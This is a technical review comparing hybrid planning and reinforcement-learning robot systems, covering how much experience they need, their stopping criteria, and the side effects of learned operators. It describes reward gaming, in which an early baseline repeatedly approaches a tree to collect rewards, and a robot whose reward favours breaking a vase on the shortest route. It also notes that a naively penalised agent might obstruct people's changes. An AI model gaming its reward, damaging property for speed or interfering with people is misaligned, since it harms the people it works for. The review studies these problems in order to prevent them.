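The last row gives a range because the 200,000 steps could be a total for all three learners or a count for each. Either way, counting only the winner's steps would leave out the other two learners' experience.

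Li and colleagues trained their bridge policy in cycles of five trajectories, and it converged around the 30th cycle, which gives 30 × 5 × 100 = 15,000 steps at most. But the learner treats a call to the planner as one action, however many moves the planner then makes. In the Doorknobs domain, one action can also take the robot along a whole path computed by a motion planner. The robot may therefore have made many more than 15,000 low-level movements.

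RAPid-Learn's counts have the same problem. Its fastest result was 1,300 steps, in the hard axe scenario. The stopping rule requires about 100 episodes, so the average episode, including the early failures, can have lasted only about 13 steps. Episodes can be this short because "approach axe" and "approach tree" each count as one step, even when the agent has to cross the grid.

Sarathy and colleagues do not give the average length of SPOTTER's episodes, so the episodes can't be converted to steps exactly. If they averaged 50 steps, 20,000 episodes would be a million steps. The agent was allotted 20,000 episodes but may have learned a usable operator well before the end. In the longer experiment on the same puzzle, the first one appeared before episode 10,000.

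The comparison with SPOTTER's baselines depends partly on how quickly each agent stopped exploring. The share of random actions in episode $t$ was

$$\epsilon(t) = 0.05 + 0.85\,e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 100}{N}$$

where $N$ is the planned number of episodes. If the baselines used this formula in their runs of 2,000,000 episodes, they were still choosing about 18% of their actions at random after 800,000. A shorter schedule might have let them converge sooner.

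### When a system counts as having learned

HyGOAL and Bi-Model stop when they succeed often enough in test episodes, while SPOTTER accepts an operator when its estimated value is high enough. These criteria measure different things because value also depends on speed. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, always on its $n$-th step, its value at the start is

$$V = p\,\gamma^{\,n-1}$$

With SPOTTER's discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

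| Behaviour | Value | Success above 80%? | Value above 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always succeeds on step 5 | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| succeeds 85% of the time, on step 5 | 0.82 | yes | no |
| always succeeds on step 20 | 0.83 | yes | no |
| always succeeds on step 200 | 0.14 | yes | no |

In the grid world, SPOTTER's threshold is the stricter of the two because it requires both a short route and an average success rate of at least 90%. An arm that needs 200 small movements to place a can would never meet that threshold, even if it never failed.

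SPOTTER also applies its threshold to an estimate, which lags behind the actual behaviour. If the estimate starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, it takes 22 tries to pass 0.9, even for an action that always reaches the target immediately.

The test used for the arm can err in the other direction. To pass, a policy must succeed in more than 80% of 20 episodes, which means at least 17. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has an 11% chance of passing one such test and a 43% chance of passing at least one of five. Since training stops at the first pass, some runs may end early through luck.

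RAPid-Learn's rule looks the strictest, but two versions of RAPid-Learn that met it in the hard axe scenario succeeded in only about 85% of later trials.

### What the counts leave out

All the hybrid systems start with knowledge that someone had to supply. SPOTTER has hand-written controllers for walking to objects, picking them up and using the key. Li and colleagues wrote their planner's operators by hand, along with fluents such as whether two cells are adjacent. The arm in the Bi-Model experiments could already do the original task almost perfectly, and the adaptation counts exclude any training needed for that. Every system also has a working detector.

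The baselines also needed training that their step counts leave out. Goel and colleagues trained them on the original crafting task before changing anything, which took 247,000 steps for actor-critic transfer and 1,480,000 for policy reuse. Including this training would raise the total for actor-critic transfer in the hard axe scenario from 98,000 steps to 345,000. The comparison would be one-sided, though, unless it also accounted for the planning model that RAPid-Learn received ready-made.

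The baselines also needed carefully designed rewards. With a reward only for the finished pogo stick, they couldn't learn even the original task. In an early version with extra rewards for intermediate steps, the agent learned to turn away from a tree and approach it again until the episode ended. The researchers then made each reward depend on whether the step was useful at that stage of the recipe.

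Returning to the point of failure also takes effort. RAPid-Learn replays its plan up to the failed operator at the start of every episode, and its published algorithm counts steps only after the replay. If an operator fails late in a long plan, the uncounted steps could outnumber the counted ones. HyGOAL, as Lorang and colleagues describe it, starts each training episode from the state in which the operator failed. A simulator can restore that state directly, but on a physical robot someone would have to put the can back in the gripper and move the arm back into position.

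Testing also uses experience. After every 20,000 training steps, Lorang and colleagues ran 20 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps each to measure Bi-Model's success. If every test episode ran to its limit, testing would take as many steps as training.

### Hours on a physical arm

Bi-Model's slowest adaptation was to a pole standing between the pick-up area and the bin, which took 385,000 steps on average. Suppose a physical arm receives 20 commands a second and someone needs 30 seconds to reset the scene after each episode. Both numbers are assumptions. If every episode ran for 1,000 steps, the time would be:

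| Activity | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| training movements | 385,000 ÷ 20 per second | 5.3 |
| test movements | 19 tests × 20 episodes × 50 seconds | 5.3 |
| resets | 765 episodes × 30 seconds | 6.4 |
| total | | 17.0 |

At 5 commands a second, the training movements alone would take 21 hours. A laboratory could manage this, but a robot at work would spend at least two shifts learning to deal with a pole in its way. Even after training, Bi-Model succeeded only 71% of the time.

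### Where the savings come from

A nearer target probably saves the most experience, because random exploration becomes much less likely to succeed as the required sequence gets longer. If an agent has six actions and only one sequence works, it needs 1,296 attempts on average to find a sequence of four steps and about 1.7 million to find one of eight. Real tasks usually have several solutions, so the growth is less extreme, but a planner that covers half the steps can still reduce the number of attempts by far more than half.

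The experiments support this. SPOTTER's baselines and the pure learners on the robot arm had to learn the whole task, and they took far longer than the hybrid systems or never succeeded. These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the nearer target, because the planner also lets the hybrid agent start learning further into the task.

Guided exploration has a smaller measured effect. Across RAPid-Learn's five scenarios, the faster of the two guided versions ranged from slightly slower than plain exploration to 1.7 times as fast. Guidance mattered more without the ready-made "approach" actions, when the system learned the hard fire scenario only with guided exploration.

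The crafting baselines show that denser rewards can determine whether an agent learns at all. Their effect on learning speed is harder to measure on the arm. Bi-Model, which uses staged rewards, needed only slightly fewer steps overall than HyGOAL, and the researchers took HyGOAL's results from the earlier study instead of running the two systems side by side.

Coarser actions shorten the sequence the agent has to discover. If walking to the axe takes twelve moves, an "approach axe" action replaces twelve choices with one, but someone must write the routine that carries it out. Two of SPOTTER's baselines had such actions but no planner to choose between them, and they still learned far more slowly than SPOTTER.

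### Learning what must happen to the objects

In *Fixing symbolic plans with reinforcement learning in object-based action spaces*, Thierauf and Scheutz go further and remove the robot from training. Their simulation contains only the objects, and the learner moves them directly. An action might slide a drawer outwards at 0.1 metres per second, or lift a block. The learner receives a reward of 1 when the symbolic goal holds, for example when the block is on the table, and 0 otherwise.

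In their demonstration, the block is inside a closed filing cabinet, and the planner does not know that the drawer has to be open before the robot can reach it. The system fills the gap in three stages:

1. The learner finds a sequence of object movements that achieves the goal. The drawer opens, then the block rises and moves to the table.
2. A hand-built mapping converts each movement into a routine the robot already has, such as "open drawer" or "grab object".
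3. The robot runs these routines in order, using standard motion planning to control its joints.

If the robot has no routine for a movement, the designers remove that movement from the learner's options. The table in the simulation can't move, for instance, because the robot couldn't move the real one.

Thierauf and Scheutz ran the same learned policy on two physical robots, a Kinova arm fixed to a table and a Fetch robot with a wheeled base. The policy was not retrained for either robot, since each had its own versions of the required routines. The researchers fitted the drawer with a larger, slightly springy handle and used foam to stop the block from sliding.

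They claim a substantial reduction in training time but give no step counts or learning curves. They argue that a robot normally spends much of its training discovering how to affect objects at all, while this learner can affect them from the start. That is plausible, but the time is saved by moving the difficult part into the hand-built routines. The method can discover that a drawer has to be open before the robot takes out a block, but it can't teach the robot to pull the drawer open, which the language-model-guided system of Lu and colleagues has to learn.

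The physical trials also do not show how much practice a real robot would need, because all the learning took place in simulation. The physical trials of ReSYNC and RecoveryChaining likewise tested policies that had already been trained.

### One task or many

For an agent that repeats one fixed task, the shorter routes that SPOTTER's baselines eventually found are a serious objection to the hybrid approach. But the agent also has to recover the cost of finding them. If $C$ is the number of steps spent on learning and $s$ the number of steps each later run takes, pure reinforcement learning pays off after

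$$N = \frac{C_{\text{pure}} - C_{\text{hybrid}}}{s_{\text{hybrid}} - s_{\text{pure}}}$$

runs. Suppose the hybrid agent takes 30 steps per run and the pure learner 25, and that the pure learner needs 760,000 more training episodes of 25 steps each. The extra training costs 19 million steps and saves 5 steps per run, so it pays off after 3.8 million runs. The route lengths are invented, but the difference in episodes matches the gap between SPOTTER's total budget of 40,000 and the earliest convergence of its baselines, at 800,000.

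The comparison favours the hybrid agent even more if the goal changes. A policy trained for one goal may be useless for the next, so the pure learner may have to repeat most of its training. The hybrid agent can reuse a learned operator in a new plan. If learning an operator takes 100,000 steps and ten tasks use it, that averages 10,000 steps per task. Thierauf and Scheutz make the same argument using the example of a box. If an agent's planner includes the fact that the box can be opened, the agent can use this later to fetch something from inside, while a pure learner would have to discover it again.

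This reply works only if the operator still applies in the later tasks. Several of the systems have been through some test of reuse:

| System | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER | the goal, in the same rooms | solved without new learning |
| Bridge policy | more doors and larger worlds | solved by repeating the same policy |
| HyGOAL | the obstacle, starting from the previous policy | success fell in three of the four cases with reported figures |
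| Thierauf and Scheutz | the robot, with the same task | worked with the second robot's own routines |
| ReSYNC | the task, including the order of actions | 96% success in the drawer tasks |

SPOTTER's test is the clearest example of an agent reaching a new goal without further learning, but it covers only one operator and one new goal in an unchanged layout. The bridge policy works in new layouts, but only for the kind of obstacle it trained on. Bi-Model's experiments do not test reuse, because the researchers reset the agent to its original abilities before each new change.

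ReSYNC has the strongest results on new tasks, but learning a reusable description of a skill takes extra experience. After ReSYNC had learned a recovery skill, it needed up to 6,400 more trajectories before the planner could use that skill. Spread over a hundred tasks, 6,400 trajectories come to 64 per task, but over two tasks they come to 3,200 per task, and learning both tasks separately could easily take less experience.

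## Side effects that the learned operators bring in

An agent that reuses a learned operator in ten tasks also repeats, ten times over, whatever else the behaviour behind it changes. Side effects can arise at three points:

- during exploration, before the agent has learned anything useful;
- in the finished policy, if it leaves a lasting change behind each time it runs;
- in the planner's model, if the operator omits a change that the policy makes.

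Damage during training, damage during execution, and effects missing from the operator's description can each occur without the others. A robot may break cups while it learns to open a cupboard, yet end up with a policy that never touches a cup. Another policy may break a vase on every run even though its operator correctly lists "the vase is broken" as an effect. An operator may also omit a harmless effect, such as a change in the direction the robot faces, and the plan may then fail if its next step depends on that direction.

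*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as a change that a plan makes to a fluent when the goal does not require that change. So the broken vase remains a side effect even when the operator lists it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) extends the definition to any change in the real world, since an inaccurate model may not predict the change. Both definitions are useful here because describing the damage correctly in an operator does not stop the planner from causing it.

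### A vase on the short route

Suppose a household robot has a hand-written operator *move*, whose precondition is that the robot is at the desk and whose effect is that it is at the charger. Someone leaves a heavy box in the usual path, so *move* fails and the robot has to learn another way. It can take a 4-step route that knocks a vase off a side table, or an 8-step route that goes around the table. Either way, it docks and earns a reward of 1.

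With a discount factor of 0.95, a route of $n$ steps followed by docking has a return of $0.95^n$:

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.815 \qquad\qquad 0.95^8 \approx 0.663$$

The learner therefore breaks the vase. It would do the same with the reward settings of the published systems:

| Reward setting | 4 steps, vase broken | 8 steps, vase intact | Advantage of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| the example, discount 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.151 |
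| SPOTTER, discount 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.038 |
| bridge policy, discount 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| RAPid-Learn, 1000 for success and −1 for each other step, ignoring discounting | 996 | 992 | 4 |

The last column also gives the penalty, measured at the start of the route, above which the robot would stop preferring the short route. In the example, a penalty of 0.10 leaves the short route ahead, at 0.715 against 0.663, while a penalty of 0.20 lowers it to 0.615. A later penalty has to be larger because the learner discounts it too. If the vase breaks on the fourth step, the penalty then has to exceed $0.151 / 0.95^3$, or about 0.18.

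The penalty also has an upper limit. If the short route were the only one, a penalty worth more than 0.815 at the start would make the robot prefer not to charge at all. With a penalty between 0.15 and 0.81, the robot takes the detour if there is one and otherwise breaks the vase. Whether that is the right behaviour depends on how valuable the vase is.

The description of *move* doesn't include the vase, so if a system attaches the new policy to *move* without updating the description, the planner will predict that the vase will stay intact even when the policy breaks it.

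### What each planner would predict

Suppose the owner buys a new vase and gives the robot another task, which is to charge itself and then have flowers standing in the vase. Suppose also that the detector has a fluent for whether the vase is intact, and that each system has already learned the short route. (For SPOTTER, the learned behaviour would be a new operator alongside *move*.)

| System | Treatment of a fluent that the operator does not list | When the planner would discover the broken vase |
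|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER | unknown after the learned operator | at its next search from the actual state, but it cannot count on an intact vase even beforehand |
| RAPid-Learn | old description kept, so the vase should be intact | when the robot fails to put the flowers in |
| HyGOAL, new executor for *move* | old description kept | right after the first recovery, when it replans; in later plans, when the flowers step fails |
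| HyGOAL, new operator | observed changes recorded, so it lists the broken vase | before the robot moves, if every fluent matches the original failure |
| Bi-Model | observed changes recorded during training, but perhaps not in the permanent operator | before the robot moves if the permanent operator lists the change, otherwise when the flowers step fails |
| Language-model-guided system | effects fixed in advance, everything else assumed unchanged | when the flowers step fails, unless the language model listed the breakage |
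| Bridge policy | no operator, so no prediction | at the next call to the planner, after the vase has broken |

RAPid-Learn would have the most awkward recovery. It would try to repair the step that puts flowers in the vase, replaying its plan before each practice episode. The robot would therefore break the restored vase again before every attempt to put flowers in it.

The systems that record observed changes do better. HyGOAL's new operator lists the broken vase if the vase broke on the one run that HyGOAL compared. Bi-Model, however, may record the breakage as a transition separate from reaching the charger.

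These differences also disappear if the detector has no fluent for the vase, because SPOTTER can't mark a fluent as unknown if its model doesn't contain it, and HyGOAL can't record a change it can't detect. The charging task then looks like a complete success in every system.

### What "unknown" does for the vase

Marking the vase as unknown is the most honest of these treatments, because the planner makes no claim it can't support. In the flowers task it even protects the vase. SPOTTER finds no plan and starts exploring again, and once the robot happens to reach the charger without breaking anything, "the vase is intact" becomes one of the conditions for reward:

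| Learner's target | Reward for the short route | Reward for the long route |
|---|---|---|
| the robot is at the charger | 1 | 1 |
| the robot is at the charger and the vase is intact | 0 | 1 |

The learner for the second target has no reason to take the short route.

The vase is protected only when the goal requires it to be intact, because marking its state "unknown" only stops the planner from assuming that it is. If the goal is just to charge, the planner uses the short route without restriction. The planner doesn't penalize unknown values, so when two operators both reach the charger, it doesn't favor the one that guarantees the vase stays intact over the one that leaves its state unknown.

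SPOTTER's learned operators leave almost every fluent unknown. A more cautious planner that rejects any operator leaving an important fluent unknown would therefore reject nearly all of them until the agent had evidence about which fluents the operators preserve.

### What replanning can repair

If a recovery breaks a vase, replanning afterward keeps the next plan from relying on that vase. But the vase stays broken, and the planner treats the damage as just part of its new starting state.

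If the robot had just tipped over a plastic cup, it could stand the cup up again, but it would do so only if the goal required an upright cup. If the goal were "the robot is charged", the planner would not add steps to tidy up, even if it had an operator for doing so.

One way to change this is to have the planner try to restore the state from before the recovery. If it took its reference state after the recovery instead, it would treat the cup on the floor as normal and try to keep it there.

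The detector sets another limit. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls incomplete models inevitable because environments can be modeled only so precisely in practice. The hybrid systems exist because designers leave things out of their models, and a designer who forgot that doors can be blocked may well have also forgotten that vases can break.

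### Damage while the agent explores

An agent that explores at random will sometimes hit things. Suppose 1% of exploratory episodes break the vase. Bi-Model needed 385,000 steps on average to learn its way past a pole, which is at least 385 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The chance of at least one breakage is then

$$1 - 0.99^{385} \approx 0.98$$

and the expected number is about four. The 1% is an assumption, but even a rate of one in a thousand would give roughly a one-in-three chance.

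This kind of damage doesn't show up in the published experiments because their simulators reset the world between episodes. SPOTTER is a partial exception. An agent that finds a plan while exploring carries it out in the same world, where anything it has already broken stays broken until the reset before the next episode.

Goel and colleagues want to extend their approach to real robots, where they note that interactions cost much more. They mean mainly the cost of gathering experience, but the cost of broken objects should be counted too.

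A penalty in the reward does not prevent this damage, because a learner without a model of vases has to break one to learn that breaking it is bad. Protection during exploration has to come from outside the reward, for instance from a simulator, limits on force and speed, or a rule that blocks dangerous actions. An agent might also first discover skills that help it avoid side effects and then use them to adapt faster and explore more safely, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) presents as an open research direction.

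### Naming what must not change

The simplest remedy is to change the goal from "the robot is charged" to "the robot is charged and the vase is intact." This change has quite different consequences in the hybrid systems.

- In SPOTTER, working backwards from the goal carries the condition into the learner's target.
- In RAPid-Learn, breaking the vase leaves no plan to the goal, so the penalty for dead ends applies. The short route now earns −354 in total and the long one 992.
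- With a bridge policy, the robot earns nothing unless the vase is intact at the end. But the policy may not receive the vase's position, since the nearest object may be the box.
- HyGOAL accepts any end state in which the failed operator's effects hold. The robot is at the charger in either case, so the short route still earns the full reward.
- In the system of Lu and colleagues, the reward depends on the new operator's listed effects. The goal reaches the learner only if the language model copies "the vase is intact" into that list.

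A condition in the goal applies only at the end of the plan, so a robot could still break the vase and replace it with an identical one. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study a stricter requirement, a formula that must be false throughout the plan. The obvious method discards each state the search reaches in which the formula is true. They also learn from the search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition, and use simplified versions of the problem to recognise such states early. In a large-scale experiment, these techniques often did better than both simple discarding and methods that rewrite the condition into an ordinary planning problem.

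However, a planner can only check the states it predicts, and it treats a learned behaviour as a single step from one predicted state to the next. If the listed effects of *move* don't include breaking the vase, a planner with the avoid condition "the vase is broken" will still accept the short route. Training therefore has to enforce the same condition, for example by ending an episode without reward as soon as the detector registers a breakage.

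The main drawback of this remedy is that a person has to think of the vase. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise list several reasons why people leave such things out. They may not realise that the robot could hit a vase, or they may not know which fluents the model contains. Users without training may expect a machine to fill in the obvious, as another person would. Someone who wrote both the model and the goal by hand at least had to think about the relevant part of the world, but users have less reason to do so when the system has learned part of the model itself.

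The robot could instead ask its users about side effects. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point to a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which a planner asks which features of the world it may safely change. They also describe a planner that generates several different plans and lets the user choose among them. A user who knows that the short route passes a vase could reject it even if the model doesn't represent vases. Questions like these take people's time, and a hybrid system would have to ask them again whenever it learned something new.

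### Charging the learner for lost options

Researchers have proposed several general penalties for reinforcement learning that reduce the agent's reward when it loses abilities it would otherwise have kept, so the penalty doesn't have to mention specific objects, such as a vase.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing. If $R(s,x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$, and $b$ is the state that would have resulted from inaction, the penalty is

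$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(b,x) - R(s,x),\ 0\big)$$

In the simplest case, $R$ is 1 if the agent can reach the state and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach. If the vase is intact in half of the states and broken in the other half, breaking it puts half of all states out of reach, and the penalty is 0.5. In the vase example, the designer would have to multiply this penalty by more than about 0.30 to make the robot take the detour.

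The same arithmetic oddly penalizes the robot less for breaking a second vase than for breaking the first. Breaking the first removes half the states, and breaking the second removes half of the remainder, or a quarter of the total. With a weight of 0.5, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.125, so a four-step detour is worthwhile to avoid breaking the first vase but not the second.

Attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a set of other reward functions instead of states, and penalises the agent for changing how much reward it could get from them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for remaining able to do tasks that might come later. This added reward fits the hybrid systems well, since the argument for learning operators is that the agent will use them for other goals.

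All of these methods need a suitable point of comparison. Klassen and colleagues quote an earlier warning about naively penalising any distance from the starting state. An agent trained this way would resist changes it didn't cause, including those people make. For example, it might stop someone from throwing away dead flowers. Krakovna and colleagues report that their method creates no incentive to interfere like this, and that it discourages side effects even when the task requires an irreversible action. They leave random environments to future work on this point.

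The extra learning is likely to require a lot of experience, because the agent has to estimate what it could still achieve from each state, for many possible states or tasks. The hybrid systems save experience by learning only one short behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues approximate these estimates with a single function that takes the task as an input, and they list making it more reliable as future work. HyGOAL already trains a policy that takes a goal as an input, so its estimates for other goals might supply a rough penalty with little extra learning. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the estimates would be poor for goals the agent had seldom practised.

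In SPOTTER, a penalty could also stop a behaviour from becoming an operator, because the learner's value for the behaviour has to meet a threshold of 0.9. The short route has a value of 0.961, so a penalty of 0.07 would reduce it to 0.891 and keep it out of the planner's model. The long route, at 0.923, would still qualify. But if the robot had no way round the vase, the penalty would leave it without any operator for reaching the charger, even though the learner would still assign a higher value to breaking the vase than to doing nothing.

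Penalties for lost abilities also cover only the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the object, so it has lost no ability, but shorter agents can no longer use the object.

### Planning that preserves other agents' options

Klassen and colleagues treat side effects as a problem for the planner rather than the learner. In their main example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. If the truck takes the direct route, its oil blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that cleans the right ones leaves only one goal out of reach.

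They define three kinds of plan that limit such damage:

- a fluent-preserving plan changes as few fluents as possible beyond those in the goal;
- a policy-preserving plan interferes with as few of the other agents' intended courses of action as possible;
- a goal-preserving plan leaves as many of their goals as possible within reach, by whatever route.

Each can give more weight to some items than to others. To find such plans, they convert the problem into one that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve. For a fluent-preserving plan, the planner first reaches the real goal, then accounts for each remaining fluent with a bookkeeping action that has cost 0 if the fluent has its original value and cost 1 if it has changed. The lowest-cost complete plan is therefore the one that leaves the fewest fluents changed.

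Finding a goal-preserving plan takes more work. The planner stores a copy of the state at the end of the robot's plan. It then checks whether each of the other agents can reach its goal from that state, restoring the copy before testing the next goal. Each goal the planner gives up on adds to the cost.

The following totals cover ten of the twelve test problems. The other two repeat one of the ten with irrelevant objects added.

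| Kind of plan | Courses of action blocked, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 | Planning time for the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 40 | 6 | 0.5 s |
| fluent-preserving | 33 | 4 | 20.2 s |
| policy-preserving | 11 | not reported | 6.5 s |
| goal-preserving | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

Counting changed fluents was a poor substitute for considering the other agents' goals. In the truck problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 fluents instead of 17 but still blocked all three animals' goals. In one problem about painting floor tiles, the fluent-preserving plan changed two fluents instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. A fluent-preserving planner counts a moved chair and a broken vase equally unless someone assigns them different weights.

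Klassen and colleagues report that every version of the extra planning took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. Irrelevant objects made it much slower. In a storage problem, tripling the number of objects raised the time for a fluent-preserving plan from 7 seconds to 164, while ordinary planning stayed at 0.4 seconds. This slowness is a serious drawback for SPOTTER, which may call its planner after every exploratory step.

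The method also depends on accurate operators. If *move* omits the vase, the planner registers no change to it and reports a plan without side effects. SPOTTER's unknown values would prevent the planner from finding any plan, because neither bookkeeping action applies to a fluent with an unknown value, unless someone added a penalty for unknown fluents. HyGOAL's new operators would suit the method best because they list every observed change.

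Even with a perfect description, the planner needs an alternative, so the system would also have to learn the long route as a separate operator with its own target.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their planner protects only the goals on its list, and protecting those could make a robot disrupt other goals more. The planner accounts for what agents can do immediately after the plan, but not over a longer series of tasks. It also assumes that the other agents wait until the robot has finished.

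### Testing an operator before admitting it

A system could also run a new behaviour many times before letting the planner use it, as an agent would to find a skill's mask, the list of variables the skill changes. The system could then add fluents that never changed to the static set, which SPOTTER leaves empty, so the planner would keep more information. A person could also inspect the observed changes for anything alarming.

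HyGOAL already makes one such run, but one run says little about occasional accidents. If $n$ independent runs pass without a breakage, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$:

| Runs without a breakage | Highest plausible breakage rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

On a physical arm, a hundred runs of 50 seconds each, with 30 seconds to reset the scene, would take about 2.2 hours, much less than the 17 hours estimated for learning to get past the pole. The runs have to start from a representative range of situations, because a hundred trials with the side table empty would provide no information about the vase.

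Lorang and colleagues recommend that an agent actively test its abstracted operators in the real environment. They want to know whether an operator achieves its intended effects, but the same runs could show what else it changes. The tests can do damage, so they would need a plastic vase in place of a real one, or a simulator in place of the real environment.

The system could keep testing an operator after admitting it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest that a robot monitor whether its actions have caused or might cause side effects, and whether the goal is still achievable. In the vase example, the detector would report the breakage on the first run, and the system could suspend the operator instead of waiting for the flowers task to fail. One vase would break instead of ten. However, the system would have to check many more fluents after each action than the current systems do.

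They also argue that learning systems should record more of an action's effects than those relevant to one objective. SPOTTER records only the relevant ones.

### No direct measurements

The papers on SPOTTER, RAPid-Learn, bridge policies, HyGOAL, Bi-Model and the language-model-guided system measure success, reward and the amount of experience, but none reports how many side effects the learned behaviours had. RAPid-Learn's rubber-tree scenario shows that a repair can disrupt a later step, but it is a single designed case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. No study from 2026 or earlier that measures side effects in these hybrids was found, although one may exist.

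A basic measurement of side effects would not be difficult, because the detector already produces the fluents before and after each run. Researchers could count the changes that appear in neither the goal nor the operator. Comparing the raw states would catch more, such as an object that moved without changing any fluent. To separate the agent's effects from changes that would have happened anyway, researchers could run the same situation with the agent standing still.

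The existing test worlds would reveal little about side effects. SPOTTER's rooms contain little apart from a ball, a key and a door, and the arm in the Bi-Model experiments handles a single can. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise see the same limitation in the standard planning benchmarks, which assume that the goal specifies everything the user wants. They propose benchmarks designed to expose unsafe plans, like those that already exist for reinforcement learning. A benchmark for hybrid systems would need breakable objects near the shortest recovery path, safe but longer alternatives, and later tasks that depend on what the robot has left intact.
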